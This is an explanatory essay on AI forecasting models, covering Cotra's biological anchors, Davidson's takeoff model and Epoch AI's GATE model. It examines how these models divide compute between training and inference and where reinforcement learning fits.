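Cotra's long-horizon anchor assumes that a typical piece of feedback takes about a year. No developer trains models on feedback that slow, yet models have learned to do tasks that last hours. This is good evidence against using the length of a task as the horizon for all of training. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, had already warned that doing so would overestimate the compute required, because a developer can do most of the training on short tasks and add a little on long ones. It proposes estimating each phase of training with its own horizon. The researcher hadn't tested the idea, and doubted that anyone could measure horizons accurately enough for a forecast.

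The anchor could still be roughly right if a transformative model needs a skill it can only learn over months, such as learning a new profession as efficiently as a person does. Training compute then depends on the share of feedback that has to come from year-long attempts. If the share is 1%, the average horizon is 3.7 days, and training takes about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. If it is 0.01%, the average is 53 minutes and training takes about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, close to the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Developers have trained models on attempts lasting at most hours or days of human time, so their results don't show which share is closer to the truth.

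In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because models already do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can split most long projects into parts that take less than a year.

However, Alexander's evidence comes from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon length describes the feedback a model gets during training. A model that gets nearly all its feedback one token at a time and then completes an hour-long task is evidence for short-horizon training. To rule out the short-horizon anchor, someone would have to train a model with the required compute and find that it wasn't transformative.

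Whether any model has reached the short-horizon anchor depends on the rate of software progress. The anchor's median is 10^31 FLOP with 2020 software. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025. If software improved threefold a year over those five years, that is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 software, still well below the median. At Ho's guess of tenfold a year, it would be equivalent to 5 × 10^31 FLOP, and the anchor would look too low.

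### Longer thinking as a substitute for training

Cotra's neural-network anchors set the compute for one second of human-speed thought at 10^16 FLOP. Reasoning models can improve their answers by thinking for longer, so a smaller model might do the same work with more inference. The compute needed to train the model would then depend on how much inference its users will pay for.

If we ignore software progress since 2020, the short-horizon anchor puts training at 10^31 FLOP. At Cotra's corrected forecast of 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, training would cost $2.6 trillion and an hour of the model's work would cost about $9.50. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that, in reasoning tasks, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. A developer could therefore spend $26 billion on training and get the same work for $950 to $9,500 an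 hour.

At 10.7-fold growth a year, a developer can afford the smaller training run almost two years earlier. But few employers would pay $950 an hour for ordinary work, so the model from that run might be useful for a few very valuable tasks, such as AI research, well before it could transform the economy. If inference costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a thousandfold difference in running costs disappears in three to four years.

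There are also limits to how far longer thinking can substitute for training. The AI Futures Project notes that in METR's experiments, people usually did better on hard tasks when they had more time, while models stopped improving on tasks beyond their range. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones can make use of more time. But if a model lacks a necessary skill, it may not be able to make up for the missing training, however long it thinks.

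### Did Yudkowsky's paradigm shift happen?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the biological anchors in 2021. He thought the computation in brains and evolution was useless for forecasting when AI would arrive, and he expected a paradigm change to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of the debate, gives examples of such changes, including the move from hand-written logical rules to the tree search of the chess computer Deep Blue, and later to deep learning. A forecaster who projected one of these methods thirty years ahead would have missed the next.

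Alexander concludes in his retrospective that no such shift has happened yet. He describes the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a "kink" in the trend of METR's time horizon, which Cotra wasn't measuring. He thinks the kink was probably too small to matter much in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

Critics of the retrospective reply that this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. By their estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, instead of the usual hundred. They attribute much of the recent speed-up to inference. They say the change, though perhaps smaller than the invention of the Transformer, altered the relation between training compute and capability that Cotra's model relied on. They also object to the anchors themselves, arguing that averaging several estimates reduces random error but doesn't help if the method that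 produced them has no connection to how AI develops.

Defenders of Cotra answer that heavy inference soon costs more than hiring people, and that RL brought quick gains because developers had hardly used it before. They see inference and RL as small additions to the many orders of magnitude gained through pretraining.

The available estimates support Alexander's view of the size of the effect. Ho and Berg found that the step to reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute. That is one of the twelve orders of magnitude, or about one year of progress at the measured growth rate. The software error alone made Cotra's forecast more than eight years too late, and the threefold rate that corrects it comes from pretraining. The critics have a better case about method, because a forecaster who watched only the largest training runs would have missed the improvement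 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Yudkowsky also had an argument for earlier dates that didn't depend on a new paradigm. He argued that either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected, or researchers would look for something better and probably find it before the 2050s. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, and that deep learning did succeed sooner. He also guesses that Cotra's timeline is now shorter than the median of 2040 she gave in 2022.

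## How do takeoff models divide compute between training AI and running it?

Cotra's model stops at the year when a developer can afford to train transformative AI. Takeoff models also cover the years around that point, when companies run many copies of their AI systems and some of the copies help with AI research. Training AI and running it use the same chips, so these models need assumptions about how companies divide them between the two.

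Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Open Philanthropy, June 2023) extends Cotra's method in this way. He calls the result the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its report *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can change the inputs.

Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He estimates that automating 20% of tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

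### The training requirement and the gap

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI, meaning AI able to perform every cognitive task, would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he took Cotra's median for transformative AI, 10^35 FLOP, and multiplied it by ten because AGI is probably harder. For AI that can perform 20% of tasks, he guessed 10^32 FLOP. He calls the four orders of magnitude between the two thresholds the effective FLOP gap.

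The evidence for the size of the gap is weak, and Davidson thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is possible. GPT-3 took about 300 times more effective compute than GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a tenfold larger brain would cover most of the human range, and a tenfold larger model needs about 100 times more training compute. But this comparison ignores that AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others.

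If the requirement for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap lowers the 20% threshold, so AI starts to speed up research earlier. This makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner.

### Performing a task and automating it

The model separates being able to perform a task from being able to automate it. One copy of a system is enough to show that AI can perform a task, but to automate it, companies must run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion comparable emails a day before it has automated email.

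Each level of automation therefore has a running requirement as well as a training requirement. For full automation, Davidson set the running requirement at 10^16 FLOP/s per copy with 2020 algorithms. Software progress lowers both requirements equally, because he treats doubling software efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of chips. This assumption greatly affects the number of copies.

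Davidson expected AI to be cheaper than people almost as soon as it could do their work. An Nvidia A100 chip cost about $1 an hour to rent and delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s. The human brain is usually estimated to perform 10^15 FLOP/s, so matching it would cost about $10 an hour. In a footnote, Davidson acknowledged that AI might be very expensive to run when it can first do a task and become cheaper later. In that case, he added, forecasters should pay more attention to when automation becomes profitable than to when AI can first do the task.

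### Fixed shares of the world's chips

Davidson doesn't calculate which division of compute would serve companies best. He assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to the value of AI when it can automate about 6% of tasks, and then sets limits on how companies use the world's chips:

- The share in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches about 10% of the computation that the world's chips could do in a year. A developer could reach this by using 30% of the chips for four months.
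- The share that runs AI systems doing software research rises quickly to about 20%.

The model also counts compute for experiments, which limits software research. Adding more AI researchers helps less and less without chips to test their ideas on.

These limits are guesses about what companies would be willing and able to do. Davidson says the framework's weaknesses include not modeling companies' incentives and leaving out data and training environments. Both omissions became more important after 2024, when developers began to buy large numbers of RL tasks and to vary how long a model thinks.

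### Thinking longer in place of training

Davidson's model lets companies make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the trained system on each task. Davidson based this partly on an OpenAI result in mathematics, in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best improved performance as much as making the system 30 times larger. He thought this trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, or possibly more. The model limits how far the trade can go, and this limit is one of the seven inputs that most affect takeoff speed.

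In his example, a developer does a training run of 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of the full requirement. It then uses enough compute to run 100 billion copies of the full-sized system, but gets only as much work as a billion copies would do. The developer has used 100 times more inference to make up for 100 times less training. Elsewhere he suggests a worse rate, at which 100 times more inference makes up for a training run 10 times smaller. Both rates fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson later estimated for language models.

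The trade has little downside in this model because compute for running AI is so plentiful. Using his best-guess requirements, Davidson calculated that companies could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time they had trained the first one. Even a hundredth of that number would be far more workers than AI research could use.

### From automated research to more compute

The model runs in short time steps. In each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run from spending, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can perform. The model then adds AI's contribution to software research, hardware research and economic output, and calculates the three inputs for the next step.

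AI's contribution depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow the work. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between 1 / (1 − x) and, with Davidson's best guess for these bottlenecks, 1 / (1 − x)^3. At x = 0.5, the factor is 2 if the only change is that people move to the half of the work that AI can't do, and 8 if AI labour on the other half is unlimited.

More research then improves software and hardware at rates that Davidson estimated from historical data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, or a factor of 2.4. For hardware, each doubling of cumulative research spending yields roughly five doublings of the FLOP that a dollar buys, or a factor of 32. But hardware research has been growing slowly from a large base, so faster spending takes years to affect chip prices.

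With Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if AI gives no help and about 5 years if it does. Once AI does the research, the loop can also run on software alone, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Davidson gave about a 65% chance that this would make software progress accelerate for a time without additional hardware.

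That result depends on software reducing the compute needed to run AI as well as to train it. Suppose a doubling of training efficiency multiplies the number of copies by 2^γ, where γ is 1 in Davidson's model. Leaving aside experiments, duplicated effort and any improvement in the quality of each copy, progress accelerates only if 1.25 × γ is greater than 1, so γ must be above 0.8. Reasoning models complicate this because part of their improvement comes from writing far more tokens. If a forecaster counts the whole tenfold gain estimated by Ho and Berg as better software, the takeoff model will run ten times as many copies, even though each task needs more compute than before.

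### The median date

The *Takeoff speeds* summary reports several dates for full automation, and secondary accounts cite different ones. Davidson's main result comes from 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible.

| Version of the model | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| Best-guess inputs, without the trade for longer thinking | 2044 |
| Best-guess inputs, with the trade | about 2039 |
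| Median of the simulations | 2043 |
| Median of the simulations if the typical training requirement is 10^31 FLOP | late 2033 |

The published median is therefore 2043, which Astral Codex Ten also gives. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives 2040 for the settings Davidson chose. That date may come from his best-guess run with the trade included, since he says including it brings the date forward by about five years.

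The simulations give a 10% chance of full automation before about 2030 and a 20% chance that it comes after 2070. The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, shorter than in the best-guess run, partly because a low training requirement rules out a large gap.

Davidson compares his model's date of 2043 with 2053 for Cotra's model. Her own median was 2050, but his version of her forecast includes the tenfold higher requirement for AGI. In the best-guess run, about six years of the difference between the models come from AI's help with research and the economy, and about two from faster growth in spending.

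### How many copies can the training chips run?

The abundance of copies follows from a simple calculation. If a developer trains a system with C FLOP over t seconds and each copy needs r FLOP/s, the chips from the training run can afterwards run this many copies:

N = C / (t × r)

A training run of 10^27 FLOP that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs chips that do about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If a copy of the model needs 10^15 FLOP/s to work at human speed, those chips can run about 116,000 copies. If each task then takes 100 times more reasoning, the same chips can do the work of only about 1,160 of the original copies.

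| Training run, over 100 days | FLOP/s per copy | Copies | Equivalent if each task takes 100 times more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^15 | 116,000 | 1,160 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 10^16 | 116,000 | 1,160 |
| 10^36 FLOP, in 2020 terms | 10^16 | 12 trillion | 120 billion |

The last row uses Davidson's best guesses and gives a result close to his 10 trillion. Heavy reasoning makes no practical difference there, because 120 billion workers are still many times the human population. In the other two rows, heavy reasoning reduces the developer's large new workforce to the size of a medium-sized company.

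Forecasters have often argued that whoever trains the first human-level AI could immediately run a great many copies. Davidson relied on this argument when he expected the first AGIs to increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold, and superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks, to follow probably in less than a year. But he noted that if AGI takes less than 10^28 FLOP to train, companies may be unable to run enough copies to speed up research much.

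Suppose 20,000 people work on software for the leading AI systems, which is consistent with Davidson's estimate of tens of thousands. An AI copy can work all 168 hours a week, so it does as much as about four people working 40 hours each. The 116,000 copies in the first row would equal almost 490,000 full-time researchers, far more than a tenfold increase. If each task took 100 times more reasoning, they would equal about 4,900 researchers, adding only a quarter to the human workforce.

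Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if developers of reasoning models reach human-level performance by using much more inference for each task, they can run fewer copies at once, and the first human-level systems may be expensive to use.

At the rate Epoch AI estimates costs are falling, a hundredfold cost disadvantage disappears in two to three years, and the developer can add chips in the meantime. That delay matters little for a forecast of the 2030s as a whole. It matters more for takeoff, because Davidson's median takeoff is about as long. During that time the developer would have a limited supply of human-level AI and would probably use it first for the most valuable work, including AI research.

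Heavy inference also reduces how many copies of the first human-level AI companies could run. In Davidson's model, they can get that system earlier by using more compute to run each copy. If training requires as much as 10^36 FLOP, companies have enough compute to make this trade many times over. If it requires closer to 10^28, they get the system earlier but can run only a few copies.

### How much should a developer spend on each?

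When training and inference compute can substitute for each other, a developer can look for the cheapest combination. Epoch AI has argued that the developer should then spend similar amounts on each. In a simple version of the argument, performance rises with T^a × I^b, where T is training compute and I is inference compute. For a fixed total, performance is highest when T / I = a / b.

The exchange rates from earlier studies give a value for this ratio. If a tenfold increase in training compute improves performance as much as a k-fold increase in inference compute, then a / b equals the base-10 logarithm of k. Villalobos and Atkinson put k between 10 and 100 for most language tasks, so a / b lies between 1 and 2, and the best share for training is between 50% and 67%. A tenfold difference in the exchange rate therefore changes the best share by only about 17 percentage points. Jones's result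 for Hex, in which k is about 15, gives a share of 54%.

A lopsided budget wastes a lot of compute. If a = b = 1 and the total is 100 units, an equal split between training and inference gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while putting 90 units into training and 10 into inference gives 90 × 10 = 900.

The number of users doesn't change the best split between training and inference either. If twice as many people use the model, each gets half as much inference, which lowers performance by the same factor however the developer divides its compute. A company with more users will usually have more revenue, and should then increase both budgets.

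The argument fails for tasks that a model cannot do however long it thinks, and for tasks on which longer thinking has stopped helping, because extra inference compute cannot replace training compute there. It also assumes that developers know the exchange rate between the two in advance, but they must choose the size of a training run months before they know how people will use the model.

If developers use similar amounts of compute for training and inference, the number of AI copies their training chips could run is a fair estimate of how many they will actually run, because their inference chips can run about as many.

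### What developers actually spend

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute. Together with the R&D compute figures that Epoch AI took from press reports, it shows how the company's split between R&D and other uses of compute changed in a year.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute spending | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
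| R&D compute | about $5 billion | about $9 billion |
| R&D share | about 74% | about 55% |

R&D here covers both final training runs and experiments, and the final runs appear to be a small part of it. One Epoch AI estimate puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 at $400 million. If that is right and all of it was spent in 2024, the run accounted for about 6% of the year's cloud spending. Experiments and other training accounted for most of the rest.

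Whether OpenAI's budget matches the theory depends on what counts as training. In 2025 it had about $7 billion left for inference, many times the probable cost of any single final training run. But a company runs experiments to improve its next model, so it makes sense to count them as part of the cost of producing that model. With experiments included, the 2025 split between training and inference is close to even.

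The split also depends on which chips are counted as OpenAI's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI's figures probably leave out. Epoch AI thinks these chips could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's compute, all of it for inference. If they added the full 25%, R&D's share in 2025 would fall from 55% to about 44%.

Anthropic seems to have divided its compute similarly. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI says most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training. Anthropic's models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms brought in 20% to 25% of its inference revenue and used roughly 10% of its compute. If all inference earns about the same revenue per unit of compute, inference as a whole used 40% to 50% of Anthropic's compute.

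These figures can't show that developers are following an optimal plan. OpenAI's R&D share fell by almost 20 percentage points in a single year, but that could be due to growth in its customer base rather than any calculation of exchange rates. There are also no comparable figures for 2026, when demand for coding agents rose sharply.

OpenAI's whole fleet can run far more copies of a model than the chips used for one training run can. At the end of 2025, the fleet was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. If these chips work at a third of their theoretical speed for 8-bit arithmetic, half of the fleet can run about 570,000 copies of a model that needs 10^15 FLOP/s. If each task takes 100 times more reasoning, those copies finish only as many tasks as 5,700 would without the extra reasoning. To run more copies, OpenAI would have to take chips away from the training and experiments that produce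 its next model.

The largest training runs still use far less than Davidson's limit of 10% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Running non-stop at full speed, those chips would do about 10^30 FLOP in a year. Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.05% of that, so the largest run could grow about 200-fold before reaching the limit. Davidson expected there to be room for 10- to 100-fold growth by 2030.

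However, no single developer has access to most of those chips. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute for all purposes, so it could have reached Davidson's limit only by devoting nearly all of that compute to one training run for a year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute for training and inference can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips.

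### The re-run with newer data

John Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures in the same report card that supplied the growth rates for the audit of Cotra's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the recalculated model gives a date of about 2030 for AGI. The AI Futures Project reports medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s after updating the model. It also reports a date of 2034 for GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation.

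Astral Codex Ten lists changes to spending, the price of compute, the length of training runs and software progress. These all affect how fast effective compute grows, and together they raise its growth from 3.6 to 10.7 times a year. The list includes no change to the share of chips used to run AI, the compute required to run it, or the tradeoff between training and thinking. The re-run therefore appears to have changed only the growth rates and kept Davidson's division of compute.

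In a rough calculation, the growth rates alone come within about two years of the new date. If software has improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Davidson's 10^36 is about 8 million times more, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close that gap in 6.7 years, in early 2032. AI's help with research, or a modest use of the trade between training and running compute, could account for the remaining two years.

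The number of copies in 2030 is much less certain than the date. If hardware compute for the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it reaches about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in mid-2030. Spread over 100 days, that is 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. For this run to match 10^36 FLOP with 2020 software, software would have to be about 3 million times more efficient than in 2020. If all of that gain also reduced the compute needed to run AI, as Davidson's model assumes, the training chips could run about 12 trillion copies. If none of it did, each copy would still need 10^16 FLOP/s, and the chips could run 3.5 million. If each task also took 100 times more reasoning, those 3.5 million copies would do the work of 35,000.

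## What does Epoch's GATE model say about automation, and where does RL fit in it?

In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which calculates the shares of the world's compute that companies would use to train AI and to run it. Davidson set limits on those shares himself. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe the model's equations in *GATE*, and readers can change its assumptions in a public simulator.

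The model is a loop. The world invests part of its output in chips and research, which increase effective compute. Some of this compute trains AI to do more kinds of work, and the rest runs AI workers. These workers raise output, which leaves more to invest the next year.

### From investment to effective compute

Effective compute is C = Q × S, where Q is the computation that the world's AI chips can do in a year and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. The stock of chips changes each year by

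dQ/dt = I × H − 0.3 × Q

- I is what the year's new chips would cost at the normal price.
- H is the yearly computation that a dollar of chips provides. It starts at 10^18 FLOP, based on the H100.
- 0.3 is the share of chips lost each year to failure or obsolescence.

Expanding quickly costs more than the normal price, because chip factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, total spending on chips is

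(Q / 8H) × ((2 × I × H / Q + 1)^4 − 1)

Adding chips equal to 10% of the existing stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price per chip, and adding 100% costs ten times the normal price.

Research improves software at the rate

(dS/dt) / S = θ × S^(−φ) × B^λ × Λ

- B is yearly spending on software research, initially $5 billion.
- θ is a constant that makes the initial growth rate come out at 70% a year.
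- λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%.
- φ is about 0.11 and makes further improvements harder to find.
- Λ falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches its maximum efficiency, 10,000 times the 2025 level by default.

After software has improved a hundredfold, it would improve by about 21% a year on the original research budget. Hardware follows an equation of the same form, starting at 27.5% a year, and can improve up to 100,000-fold. Unlike better software, which makes every existing chip more useful, better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips.

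The 70% figure is well below Epoch AI's threefold estimate for language models. Epoch AI chose the lower figure because progress towards automating all tasks is probably slower than progress on a narrow benchmark. Cotra had used the same argument for her software forecast, which turned out to be much too low.

In the GATE paper's equations, AI research depends only on money, so AI speeds up research by making the world richer. The model has no AI researchers who directly improve their own software. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes GATE as dividing AI research into tasks that AI gradually automates, which doesn't match the equations.

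### From training compute to automated tasks

GATE ranks all the work in the economy on a scale from 0 (easiest for AI) to 1 (hardest). The size of the largest training run determines how far up the scale AI can automate tasks. The model treats training as one run that continues indefinitely, so each year's training compute adds to the total.

With the default settings, the share of tasks that AI can do is

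f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C* − 30.6) / 5.9

log C* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, adjusted for inference. The share stays at 10% until C* reaches 10^30.6 effective FLOP, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each order of magnitude. At 10^36.5 FLOP, AI can do every task. This gradual rise is Davidson's effective FLOP gap, applied to all work, physical as well as cognitive.

The inference adjustment is

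C* = C_T × ι^(1/m)

- C_T is the training compute accumulated so far.
- ι is the largest useful increase in inference compute, 100,000-fold by default.
- m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one of training, 2 by default.

Extra inference therefore lets a training run handle tasks that would otherwise need 100,000^(1/2), or about 316, times as much training compute. In GATE, AI can begin to automate new tasks after about 10^28 FLOP of training, roughly 23 times Grok 4's total, and can do all tasks after 10^34 FLOP.

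Erdil and colleagues take their default requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra's report and give a range of 10^33 to 10^41. But Cotra's estimate assumes 2020 software, while GATE uses 2025 software as its baseline, and the paper appears not to adjust for the difference. If software efficiency tripled each year from 2020 to 2025, GATE's default is about 240 times higher than Cotra's estimate implies.

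### AI workers and output

As in Davidson's model, automating a task also takes enough compute to run the AI. The number of AI workers on task i is the inference compute assigned to it divided by the yearly compute that one worker needs:

R_i = max(1, training requirement of task i / C_T)^2 × 10^(15 + 9i)

The first part is a penalty for relying on inference in place of training. If a task needs ten times more training than the largest run so far has had, AI can still do it, but each worker needs 100 times more compute. The limit is 316 times more training, at which point each worker needs 100,000 times more compute. The second part is the minimum compute. For the easiest task, this is 10^15 FLOP a year, about what a 1990s program would need to read 20 printed characters a second. For the hardest, it is 10^24 FLOP a year, about 30 times the usual estimate for the human brain.

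The model then combines human and AI labour. The paper uses T for two different quantities, so E here stands for the total effective labour:

E = (∫ (L_i + N_i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

- L_i and N_i are the human and AI workers on task i.
- ρ is −0.65, which means that more work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another.
- Y is world output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is a constant.

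If AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and everyone moves to the other half, effective labour rises by a factor of 2^2.54, or 5.8. It cannot rise further until AI takes over more tasks, because human work is the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess for research has the same form and gives a factor of 8.

### Who decides how much to invest?

GATE has no separate companies or governments. One imaginary decision-maker, a "social planner" in economists' terms, divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research. The planner also divides compute between training and inference. The aim is to make this sum over all future years as large as possible:

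∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

- c is consumption per person in year t.
- β is 5% a year, the rate at which the planner discounts later consumption.
- g is population growth, 0.25% a year.
- η is 1.45, and makes additional consumption worth less to people who already consume a lot.

A program starts with a guess at a 160-year plan and adjusts it until it stops improving, because no formula gives the solution. In the default version, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task.

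Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the results:

- **Investment.** Spending on compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025. Most of it comes before AI produces much, because the planner expects large returns later.
- **Automation.** Even with low returns to research, the world gets enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.
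- **Growth.** While automation is under way, the economy grows 2 to 20 times faster than its recent 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%.

With the default settings, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and recommends using the model for qualitative patterns rather than precise numbers.

Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. One lowers the returns to research, by a factor of 8 by default, to reflect that companies cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The other adds uncertainty about how much AI can automate. Suppose the planner assigns a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at 80%, and 20% that it reaches all of them. Once AI automates more than half, the chances of the other two outcomes rise to 60% and 40%. (The documentation gives 55% and 45%,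 which doesn't match the formula in the paper.) Investment then rises in steps as AI passes each possible stopping point.

### If each AI worker needed ten times more compute

Suppose every AI worker needs ten times more compute to do the same work, with no gain in ability. The effects below come from the equations, not from a run of the simulator.

The share of tasks that AI can do, f, doesn't change directly, because its formula doesn't include the compute needed to run each task. The same inference compute supports a tenth as many AI workers, and the loss of output depends on how scarce those workers already were. The table holds capital and total compute fixed, and assumes that all automated tasks need the same amount of compute to run.

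| Tasks automated | AI workers before | AI workers after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 36 billion | 3.6 billion | −39% |
| Half | 3.6 trillion | 360 billion | −4% |
| All, with AI workers far outnumbering people | any number | a tenth as many | −78% |

When half the work is automated and AI workers are very abundant, losing most of them barely reduces output, because the people doing the other half limit it. After full automation, people no longer limit output, so losing most of the AI workers reduces it much more.

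The planner would also have to change the plan, because scarcer AI labour makes an additional unit of inference compute up to 10^0.65, or about 4.5, times more valuable during partial automation. This is a reason to move compute from training to inference, which delays the automation of harder tasks. Lower output also leaves less to invest, but this only slightly reduces the number of new chips. At high levels of spending, the chips added in a year rise with about the fourth root of the money spent, so a 39% cut in spending means about 12% fewer new chips.

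People would also keep doing some newly automatable tasks for longer, because AI would be too expensive. For a task that still relies on extra inference, a training run 3.2 times larger offsets the tenfold increase, since the penalty falls with the square of training compute. Higher running costs would therefore reduce output and adoption more than they would delay the year when AI can do every task. Epoch AI names the training requirement, the gap between partial and full automation, and the returns to hardware and software research as the most important parameters, and doesn't include running costs.

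### Where RL fits

The GATE paper mentions reinforcement learning once, in a footnote that lists "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as one of several phases of training. This older method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. GATE has no separate term for the RL training behind reasoning models, although it does include longer reasoning through ι and m.

A user who wants to add RL has to choose where to put it, and the choice changes the result. Take an RL run that uses a tenth as much compute as the earlier training but improves the model as much as ten times more training would. In the range where automation is rising, the options are:

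- Count it as training compute. C_T grows by 10%, and AI can do only 0.6 percentage points more of all tasks.
- Count it as better software. Once developers have trained with it, AI can do about 15 points more. But the same chips can also run ten times as many AI workers, even if the new model reasons for much longer. The improvement also uses up a quarter of all the software progress that GATE allows.
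- Count it as a tenfold increase in the useful amount of inference. AI can do about 7.6 points more, and the additional tasks are expensive to run.

The last option is the closest to how reasoning models work, but it treats an improvement from training as a fixed property of inference, because GATE keeps ι and m constant for the whole simulation. In reality, RL training taught models to use long reasoning well, so the value of inference changed within a few months. If m were 1, the optimistic end of the evidence that Erdil and colleagues cite, instead of 2, inference would extend a training run's reach by a factor of 100,000 instead of 316. AI could then do every task after 10^31.5 FLOP of training instead of 10^34.

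This makes a threshold in training compute awkward, because two developers who use the same number of FLOP can get very different systems, depending on how they divide it between pretraining and RL and which tasks they choose for RL. GATE also assumes that AI learns tasks in a fixed order, from easiest to hardest. But RL can greatly improve coding without helping with unrelated work, so progress need not follow a single scale of difficulty.

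### What GATE leaves out

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say a single measure of effective compute cannot distinguish an improvement that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities from one that makes new abilities possible. Automation could therefore come earlier or later than the model predicts.

They also leave out training data, which could make the predicted dates too early if developers run short of it, and the time it takes to move data between chips. Earlier work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggests that this delay could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. With software at its default maximum, GATE needs at least 10^30 actual FLOP to reach full automation, which is within that range.

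Other omissions mean that growth after automation could be faster than GATE predicts. In the model, technology outside AI never improves, and AI cannot help with general scientific research. Erdil and colleagues left these effects out partly because they can make growth accelerate without limit, which their solution method cannot handle.

GATE also simplifies the economy. Workers either change jobs instantly or never change them, nobody invents new kinds of work, and AI needs no robots to do physical jobs. The model has no competing companies, so it cannot show wages, prices or a race between developers. Once AI can do everything people can do, training stops, because further abilities have no value in the model.

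GATE is also hard to solve reliably. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result still holds. About a year after the release, Epoch AI said the model had more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method, and add-ons that can make simulations especially unstable.

### 2034 and Erdil's twenty years

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE's median parameters give AGI in 2034. Ege Erdil started the GATE project and developed many of its main ideas, yet his own median for the full automation of remote work was about twenty years away. Full automation in GATE also includes physical work, so it should be harder to reach than automating remote work alone.

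Epoch AI says that GATE's results show what would follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts. Several of those assumptions favour an early date for automation. The model's planner controls all of the world's AI compute, which starts at about 10^28 FLOP a year. Using half of it for training would produce, within a year, a run 100 times larger than the biggest of early 2025. Epoch AI defends the assumption of a single training run by pointing out that a few large runs already use most training compute. But even the largest real runs use a tiny share of the world's chips, and rival companies don't pool theirs.

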